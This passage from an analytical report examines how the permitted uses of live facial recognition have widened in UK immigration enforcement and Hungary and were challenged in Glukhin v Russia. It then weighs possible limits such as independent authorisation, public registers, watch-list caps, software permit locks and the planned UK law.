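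The first trial, from 10 to 12 November, covered ten sailings. According to the official figures in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a list of 1,942 entries and raised no alerts. When a second trial began on 27 November, the list, under the same rule, had 4,867 entries, two and a half times as many. That trial scanned 5,474 faces and produced two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. Together the two trials scanned about 7,500 people for one arrest, compared with about 3,100 per arrest in London in 2026.

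Immigration Enforcement's first policy left room for expansion. It described whom the watch-list would "currently" comprise and said the document would "continue to evolve" to reflect, among other things, "accepted use". Within a year, Immigration Enforcement had widened the policy twice.

| Policy | Whom officers may list | Where |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | People returning in breach of a deportation order | A port, for a time-limited trial |
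| February 2026 | Also people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime | A specified port or ports |
| October 2026 | Also people facing removal, including those who overstayed a visa or entered without permission | Also transport hubs and public events |

The February version, Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Policy*, no longer introduced the work as a time-limited trial. Carter (2026), in *Shabana Mahmood expands Uk Home Office Facial Recognition Immigration plan*, describes the version of 8 October, published by the Home Office under Mahmood. That version excludes anyone under 18 from the watch-lists and allows deployments at events that draw extra crowds and in places with "heightened community sensitivity". Carter mentions neither an end date nor a maximum length for a deployment.

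The October change added civil immigration matters to the permitted uses. Civil and criminal matters overlap, because knowingly overstaying a visa is a crime under the Immigration Act 1971, though the authorities usually remove overstayers instead of prosecuting them. The distinction still affects which data-protection rules apply. According to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), the Home Office treats its civil work as falling under general data-protection law and only its criminal work under the part written for law enforcement. The law-enforcement part generally requires biometric processing to be "strictly necessary", while general law requires a substantial public interest, which is probably easier for a government department to show.

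The Home Office argues that cameras would help it find undocumented people and resolve their cases, with less "disruption to the wider public" than repeated visits to homes and workplaces. The argument about disruption has some force where officers have the wrong address and raid a shared house at dawn. But a visit affects the people in one building, while a camera in a city centre checks everyone who walks by. Greater Manchester Police's city-centre deployments with long watch-lists scanned about 16,000 faces each. Cameras are therefore less disruptive only if disruption is measured by doors knocked on rather than people checked.

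Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch called it "shocking" that the Home Office had "quietly" prepared another massive expansion. He sees looking for people suspected of administrative breaches as fundamentally different from looking for criminals. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, points to earlier errors in eVisas, the digital records that prove a person's right to live in the country. She wants the Home Office to explain how it finds and corrects mistakes before it uses the same databases to pick targets. Computer Weekly asked the Home Office about this and received no response.

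Narita's objection is the harder one to answer, because the usual safeguards don't catch errors in the underlying records. Suppose the Home Office's records wrongly show that a Portuguese nurse's permission to stay has expired. The camera recognises her correctly, the officer correctly confirms the match by comparing the two pictures, and the log records a true alert. The policy forbids enforcement action based solely on an automated alert, but this protects her only if the officer's next check uses something more reliable than the faulty record.

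A longer watch-list also raises a bystander's risk of a false alert. If the Home Office ever listed 100,000 overstayers, that risk would be about 1 in 590 at the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured for a threshold of 0.60. The threshold at Holyhead was 0.64, which lowers the risk, and the October policy calls for restricted watch-lists. But far more people fit the new categories than are under deportation orders, so restricting the list now depends on officers' choices rather than on the category.

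On 25 and 26 November 2026, Immigration Enforcement and Greater Manchester Police scanned passers-by from two vans in Piccadilly Gardens, in central Manchester. Campaigners who were there describe the operation in Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026). On the first day they saw several police stops and some arrests, but no immigration arrests. They say officers stopped people over existing bail or licence conditions that none of them had breached, and once approached the wrong person before stopping someone else in a similar black puffer jacket. The group opposes such operations and saw only part of this one, so its account is more reliable on particular stops than on the overall results.

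According to the Home Office's sign, which the campaigners also read, officers were looking for people attempting to enter the country in breach of a deportation order. That description fits a ferry port but makes little sense beside a tram stop. The list may have been limited to people under deportation orders, which would be narrower than the policy allows, or somebody may have reused an old sign for a new kind of operation. A passer-by could not have told which, and so could not have known whom the officers were looking for.

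Parliament did not vote on any of these changes. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026) relies on implied powers under the 1971 Act, so the branch can change its list by issuing a new version of its policy. On 4 November, between the October policy and the Manchester operation, the government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that a new law would confine police use to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. The announcement does not mention the department's own immigration officers.

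### The ban on Budapest Pride

In Hungary, the change came through a bill that the government introduced on 17 March 2025 and parliament passed the next day. The new law banned assemblies that breach a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant Pride marches. People who attended a banned march could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

The same law loosened the rules on facial recognition. Hungarian police could already send a picture to the national forensic institute, which compares it with the state's collection of official photographs, but mainly in criminal cases and for the more serious petty offences. From 15 April they could do so for every petty offence, including attending a banned march, which the law also made an offence. The change needed no new database, because the institute already held the photographs.

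Rights groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued that this breached the EU AI Act. Attending a march is not among the crimes for which Article 5 permits live searches, and it carries no prison sentence of four years. The dispute is therefore about whether the searches are live. If officers photographed marchers and the institute returned names while the march was still going, the search would probably count as live under the Commission's rule of thumb, because the people would not yet have left. If officers sent the pictures the next morning, the search would be retrospective, and the Act's rules for such searches do not apply until December 2027. The critics' strongest point was that nothing in the Hungarian rules required the police to wait. The Commission said it was assessing the law.

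Marchers might not care much whether police identify them live or afterwards. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas argue in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), published before the Hungarian law, that retrospective searches may be more intrusive than live ones because police have more footage and more time. They give the example of people who fear that police could identify them months after a public event.

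Budapest's city government declared the march a municipal event, and on 28 June 2025 well over 100,000 people took part despite the threat, by the organisers' estimate, making it the largest Pride march the city had seen. In July the police announced that they would not penalise participants, because conflicting official statements could have misled them about whether the march was legal. In January 2026 prosecutors charged the mayor, Gergely Karácsony, over his role in organising the march.

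The extended power therefore led to no fines for that march, probably because fining 100,000 people would have been impractical and unpopular. The same power to search for marchers applied to a march of two hundred people in a small town, which would not be protected by its size.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on a Telegram channel, identified him, collected footage from metro cameras and arrested him in the metro a week later. According to Glukhin, officers told him the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled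 object".

In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had breached Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The court first had to decide whether police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use, so Glukhin had no record to prove it. The judges inferred that they had from how quickly they had identified him, and from the government's failure to deny it or offer another explanation.

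The court held that states using facial recognition need detailed rules on its scope and strong safeguards against abuse, and that these matter even more when the technology is used live. Russian law let the authorities process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice, wording broad enough to cover almost any case. The judges found that it did not limit the situations in which police could use facial recognition, the purposes, or the kinds of people they could look for, and that it set no procedure for authorising its use. They had "strong doubts" that such rules were clear enough to count as law.

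The judges held that, even if the rules had been adequate, no pressing social need justified the police's use of a highly intrusive technology against a man who had endangered nobody and whose offence was minor. They held that live facial recognition called for the highest level of justification.

Bridges was a bystander, while Glukhin was the person the police were looking for, and this limits how far either case reaches. Glukhin's case is therefore about who may be put on a list, and it gives someone targeted over a trivial matter a much better argument than a passer-by has. It would have supported a Hungarian marcher whom police had identified and fined. How it applies to an overstayer is less certain. A state has a recognised interest in enforcing its immigration rules, but a court would have to ask whether that interest meets the higher standard.

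Moscow is a poor example of widening in the strict sense, because the rules there contained hardly any limits to loosen. People might accept the system as a way of catching violent criminals, but from the start police could also use it to find a man with a cardboard figure. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that cameras had helped police detain hundreds of protesters. The Strasbourg judgment could not change this, because Russia had left the Convention system in 2022 and stopped carrying out the court's rulings.

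### Where limits held

These three cases are not enough to show that permitted uses will inevitably widen, because rules that stay the same rarely make the news and so are missing from the sample.

A Maine law that took effect in October 2021 bans most government use of facial recognition. Police may ask specified agencies to run a search if they have probable cause to believe that the person in a picture committed a serious crime, or if they are trying to identify someone who is dead, missing or in danger. They may not run their own system. People can sue if officials search for them unlawfully, and courts must exclude the results as evidence. The legislature had not loosened the law in its first four years.

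Detroit tightened its rules after being sued over a wrongful arrest. In January 2020 its police arrested Robert Williams after software matched his driving-licence photograph with a shoplifter on blurred video. In a settlement in June 2024, the city agreed that officers may not arrest anyone on the basis of a facial recognition result alone, or of an identity parade that follows directly from one. A federal court can enforce the agreement. In a milder example, London's Metropolitan Police removed broad watch-list categories while Thompson and Carlo were suing.

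The record elsewhere is mixed. In 2021, Virginia banned local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's approval. A year later it allowed the technology for a list of purposes, but kept a ban on using it to track people in public in real time. San Francisco has kept its 2019 ban on city use, though the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

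These places seem to differ from the others in who could change the rule and who could complain. Immigration Enforcement wrote its own list, and the people on it had no say and mostly did not know about it. Hungary's rules were set by statute, but the government had a two-thirds majority and wanted the marches stopped, and it changed them in two days. In Maine the police had to persuade a legislature that had no particular wish to widen their powers, and in Detroit a man harmed by the software was able to sue the city.

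Restraint is less durable when it depends only on the police. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars* reports that, before the Croydon pilot, the Metropolitan Police scaled back a plan for fixed cameras in the West End. In a funding document for that plan, the force had predicted that the technology "could become commonplace in our city centres and transport hubs". No rule had stopped the plan, and none prevented the force from reviving it in June 2026.

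## What could make the limits hold?

The Metropolitan Police could shelve and later revive their plan for West End cameras because nobody outside the force had to agree. Reformers want outsiders to approve deployments, or at least to be able to check them. Others would rely on fixed numerical limits, locks in the software or an Act of Parliament.

### Who approves a deployment

An authorising officer can protect all three limits at once, because each application sets out the hours, the place and the watch-list. This officer should be at least a superintendent in British forces, according to Liberty. Superintendents rank well above the team making the application, but they belong to the same force.

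Outsiders can't tell how often these officers refuse a deployment, because the London log lists only the 295 that went ahead. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited five forces and found "inconsistencies" in how they complied with data-protection law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

An older police power shows how internal approval can fail. The Terrorism Act 2000 let police stop and search people without suspicion if a senior officer authorised the searches for a set area and at most 28 days, and the Home Secretary confirmed the authorisation. In its 2010 ruling against the power, the European Court of Human Rights noted that London's police had kept renewing an authorisation for their whole district, and that no Home Secretary seemed ever to have refused or shortened one.

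In a joint statement reported in Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, 12 campaign groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, call for an independent body to authorise every live deployment. The groups would also require police to show that the person they are looking for will be at the site, and that they have tried every other way of finding that person.

No authority seems to have published figures on how many requests for live face scanning were refused. The AI Act requires national regulators to report them, but Italy's law has been in force only since 30 September.

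The best-known figures on a similar system come from the secret American court that approves intelligence surveillance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that the court had refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications since 1979. But the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators the same year that the judges' questions had led to substantive changes in 24% of applications over three months. Counting only refusals therefore understates the judges' influence, so any figures on face scanning should also include the requests that judges narrowed.

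A judge applying London's hotspot rule would probably have approved nearly all of the 280 hotspot deployments, because the rule mainly requires that crime in the area rank in the top quarter for its district. Independent approval would change much more if police also had to give a reason to expect each person on the watch-list to be there.

The workload for judges seems manageable. The Home Office has promised police in England and Wales a total of 50 vans, according to Statewatch. If each went out three days a week, police would make about 150 requests a week, or six a day for each of five judges. But judges who see six similar requests a day may start approving them by habit.

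### What the public registers show

A register lets other people notice what the police are doing, though it doesn't stop a deployment. The London and Manchester registers cover different things.

| What an outsider might ask | London | Manchester |
|---|---|---|
| How long was the watch-list? | Yes | Yes |
| How many faces, alerts and arrests were there? | Yes | Yes |
| At what time of day did the cameras run? | No, only for how long | Yes |
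| What was the purpose? | Yes | No |
| What was the similarity threshold? | Yes | No |
| Who approved it, and what did they refuse? | No | No |
| Why were these people on the list? | No | No |
| How many people did the cameras scan repeatedly? | No | No |
| How many listed people did the software miss? | No | No |

Each force could easily add the columns that the other publishes. For instance, the Manchester register shows that cameras ran in the city centre from 15:10 to 19:00 on Tuesday 28 April, when many pupils would have been going home.

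Some of the gaps are harder to fill. To count repeat scans, police would have to keep bystanders' face templates, which would be worse than not knowing the count. But they could publish their own test results on how many people on the watch-list the software misses.

The registers can also help the police. Statewatch writes that 1.7 million scans in London led to 44 arrests in the first four months of 2026. The Metropolitan Police log lists about 500 arrests for those months, so Statewatch's figure is either wrong or counts something narrower.

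There is less evidence that publication restrains anyone, and it can do so only if someone with the power to intervene reads what is published. A public register showed that Greater Manchester Police had tripled the length of their watch-lists, and the lists were still that long eight months later. In London, the judges would not decide what the matching list lengths meant.

Other records are less complete. British Transport Police's results became widely known through a campaign group, and the London log covers only live deployments, not searches of recordings or the new phone app. The Metropolitan Police told Statewatch that information on the Croydon pilot would be in an annual report due around October 2026, but the force had not posted the report by mid-November. The government plans a public registry of the AI that police use and how forces have checked its reliability. As described,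 it would not show where forces place their cameras.

### Fixed numbers

A numerical cap on the length of a watch-list would leave less room for argument than a word like "excessive". It would mainly protect bystanders from false alerts. With Corsight's software, cutting the list from 18,000 names to 1,800 lowers each passer-by's risk of a false alert from 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 57,000, and the software still recognises the same share of listed people, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. The Metropolitan Police's 2020 promise to list at most 2,500 names did not last, which shows that a cap needs to be in a binding rule.

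A minimum likelihood would link the names to the place more directly. Suppose the law let police list someone only if they had at least a 1 in 200 chance of passing the cameras during the deployment. The table applies this rule to an invented list of 17,000 people and a five-hour deployment on a suburban high street.

| Group | People | Chance that each one passes | Number expected to pass | Allowed on the list? |
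|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known tie to the borough | 16,400 | 0.03% | 4.9 | No |
| Last known address in the borough | 500 | 0.8% | 4.0 | Yes |
| Seen on that street in the past month | 95 | 2% | 1.9 | Yes |
| Known to have an appointment nearby that day | 5 | 20% | 1.0 | Yes |

The chances are guesses, but they fit what is known. About 12 of the 17,000 people on the watch-list would pass the cameras, and software that recognises 79% of them would find nine, which is about the London average. Local people make up 58% of those found in the example, and in the Croydon pilot 61% of the offences behind the arrests had taken place in the borough.

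The rule would cut the list by 96%, to 600 names. The police would find five or six people instead of nine, about 40% fewer, and the risk of a false alert would fall by a factor of 28. With a stricter minimum of 1 in 100, only 100 names would remain, and the police would find about two people.

The police have a reasonable objection to this rule. If the cameras scanned 16,000 faces, they would scan about 2,900 for each person found, up from about 1,700, unless the police also gave up sites where few eligible people were likely to pass. The rule would also end many checks on people under supervision. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office.

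Officers could also exaggerate the chance that people will turn up, to keep their names on a list. An auditor could catch this by comparing the estimates with the alerts that followed. If the police estimated that 1 in 200 of a group would turn up but only 1 in 3,000 did, they would have to lower the estimate for the next deployment.

A yearly cap on hours at each site would protect the people whom the cameras scan most often. Under a 60-hour cap, the police would have had to switch off the Croydon cameras during the deployment on 20 May 2026. No other site in the London log had reached 40 hours by mid-October.

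The cap would have ruled out 14 later deployments in Croydon, in which the police scanned about 294,000 faces and made 120 arrests. The rate, one arrest for every 2,450 faces, was better than the London average. Officers would presumably have gone elsewhere and scanned more people for each arrest. The cap would help the shop assistant on North End who passes the cameras every week, but might increase the scanning of everyone else. The law would also have to define a site by its area, or the police could start a new count by moving the cameras to the next street.

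### Limits built into the software

The software already deletes bystanders' templates automatically. This prevents a deployment from creating a searchable record of who was there, but deletion doesn't limit how long the cameras can run.

Engineers could also build a system that runs only with a permit. A judge would sign a digital file with the start and end times, the location and a code calculated from the approved watch-list. The software would compare the file with its own clock, position and list, and shut down if any of them did not match. This would enforce the limits on time and place and prevent anyone from adding names after approval.

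A lock like this would be most useful for fixed cameras, which, unlike cameras on vans, stay in place at the end of a shift. But if the police could sign their own permits, it would prevent only mistakes, not deliberate misuse. No police force seems to have published a trial of such a lock.

The London log, which staff appear to type by hand, shows why automatic records would help. Three rows have dates that seem wrong, one by a year. In six rows, the alerts classed as true or false don't add up to the total. For the protest deployment at King's Cross, the log lists three alerts and three arrests but doesn't class any of the alerts as true or false.

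On 11 March the watch-list for Croydon had 14,874 entries, over 2,300 fewer than the lists used elsewhere the day before and the day after. Either the police shortened the list for one street, which would be unusual, or the figure is a typing error.

A tamper-evident log would remove most of this doubt. The camera system would write each entry itself and add a code calculated from that entry and the previous code. Anyone who changed an old entry would have to recalculate every later code, and a regulator who received the latest code each evening would see the mismatch. The log could prove when the cameras ran and how long the watch-list was, but not whether there was a good reason for putting a person on it.

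Encryption could hide bystanders' templates even from the operator. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compare two templates without decrypting them, and only the holder of the key can read the score.

Early versions of encrypted face matching were too slow for a busy street. In *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018), Vishnu Boddeti reported about a hundredth of a second per comparison. At that speed, checking one passer-by against 17,000 names would take almost three minutes. In *HERS* (2020), Joshua Engelsma, Anil Jain and Boddeti reported searching 100 million encrypted templates in 500 seconds. If the time fell in proportion to the number of templates, searching 17,000 would take about a tenth of a second, probably fast enough for Oxford Circus.

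Encryption would help bystanders only modestly, because the software already blurs their faces and deletes their templates. It wouldn't shorten the watch-list or reduce the number of people scanned. If the police encrypted the list as well, auditors might find it harder to check who was on it.

### The planned law

The British government consulted on a legal framework between 4 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. In its consultation paper, the Home Office asked, among other things, whether some uses should need more senior or independent approval. The consultation received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

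The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government's response of 4 November, promises specific legal powers and duties for police and other public bodies. A new independent body would take over the work of existing overseers and monitor compliance. In extreme cases, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would work with this body on a legal code of practice for police, and a separate code would cover businesses.

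The planned limit on place and persons depends on how Parliament words it. The Home Office says that police use must be "intelligence led" and that officers must believe "wanted people could be present" in an area. If "intelligence led" requires information about a particular person, none of London's 295 deployments in 2026 would clearly qualify, because the police never gave that as their reason. If crime figures are enough, nearly all would. With a watch-list of 17,000, officers can honestly believe that wanted people could be present almost anywhere.

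William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises on police use of such technology, welcomed the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), however, he asks how officials will judge necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code, and whether the new body will have enough resources. He has also seen differences in practice between forces.

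Ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act, so it matters which one sets the limits. The ICO supports responsible police use but wants the legislation itself to be more specific about when and how police may use the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog responds to govt consultation on police use*. By contrast, *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) proposes putting general rules and key safeguards in the Act and the details in secondary legislation, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. That is sensible for accuracy tests, but if the rules on watch-lists are also in secondary legislation, a minister could widen them with much less debate than an Act would receive.

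The academic project PROBabLE Futures (2026) proposes making specified uses of facial recognition an offence unless police meet the legal conditions, as the Investigatory Powers Act does for covert surveillance. An injunction against a force stops future use, but an offence would also give individual officers a reason to check the conditions beforehand.

Many police officers want a clearer law too. In the *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation agreed that the current rules don't give police enough confidence to use the technology where appropriate, or the public enough confidence that police use it responsibly. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, welcomed the government's commitment in November. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, had argued in April that the only question left was "why we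 would choose not to" use facial recognition.

The government announced 40 of the 50 vans in January 2026, while its consultation was still open. The new rules are to be part of a Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not yet presented to Parliament when Webster commented on 17 November. Eight days later the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) announced an investigation into police technology, including whether the technology delivers the benefits police expect.

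### Calls for a pause or a ban

In June 2026 Big Brother Watch urged the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for a halt to the rollout until someone has audited the forces. A pause would give Parliament time to set limits before police and councils have paid for more cameras, but police would lose the arrests they make with the cameras.

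According to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), the Scottish government intends to make sure that police use would be lawful before any deployment starts. Campaigners prefer this order.

Essex Police suspended facial recognition after evaluations found risks of inaccuracy and bias, according to Computer Weekly and Biometric Update. The force's list of 77 deployments ends on 26 August 2025. Outside testing can therefore stop deployments, but the problem in Essex was the software's accuracy, not where the police used it or whom they put on watch-lists.

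In 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities went further than a pause and jointly called for a general ban on automated recognition of people's faces in public places. A ban would protect every bystander from police scanning, and it would be easier to enforce than a limit because any camera running the software would be a breach. But it would rule out live searches for abducted children.

The 12 groups behind the joint statement don't ask for that. They would allow live scanning when there is a threat to life, when police have reasonable grounds to believe someone has committed a serious crime, and in targeted searches for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. Liberty calls similar restrictions "a sensible compromise" if police are determined to keep the technology. Under Liberty's version, police would also give 14 days' notice of a deployment except in urgent cases,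 which would help both bystanders and wanted people avoid the cameras.

In London, these proposals would nearly ban current practice. The police could still search for a kidnapper at a station, but they would have to end the daily hotspot deployments or find specific evidence for each name on the watch-list.
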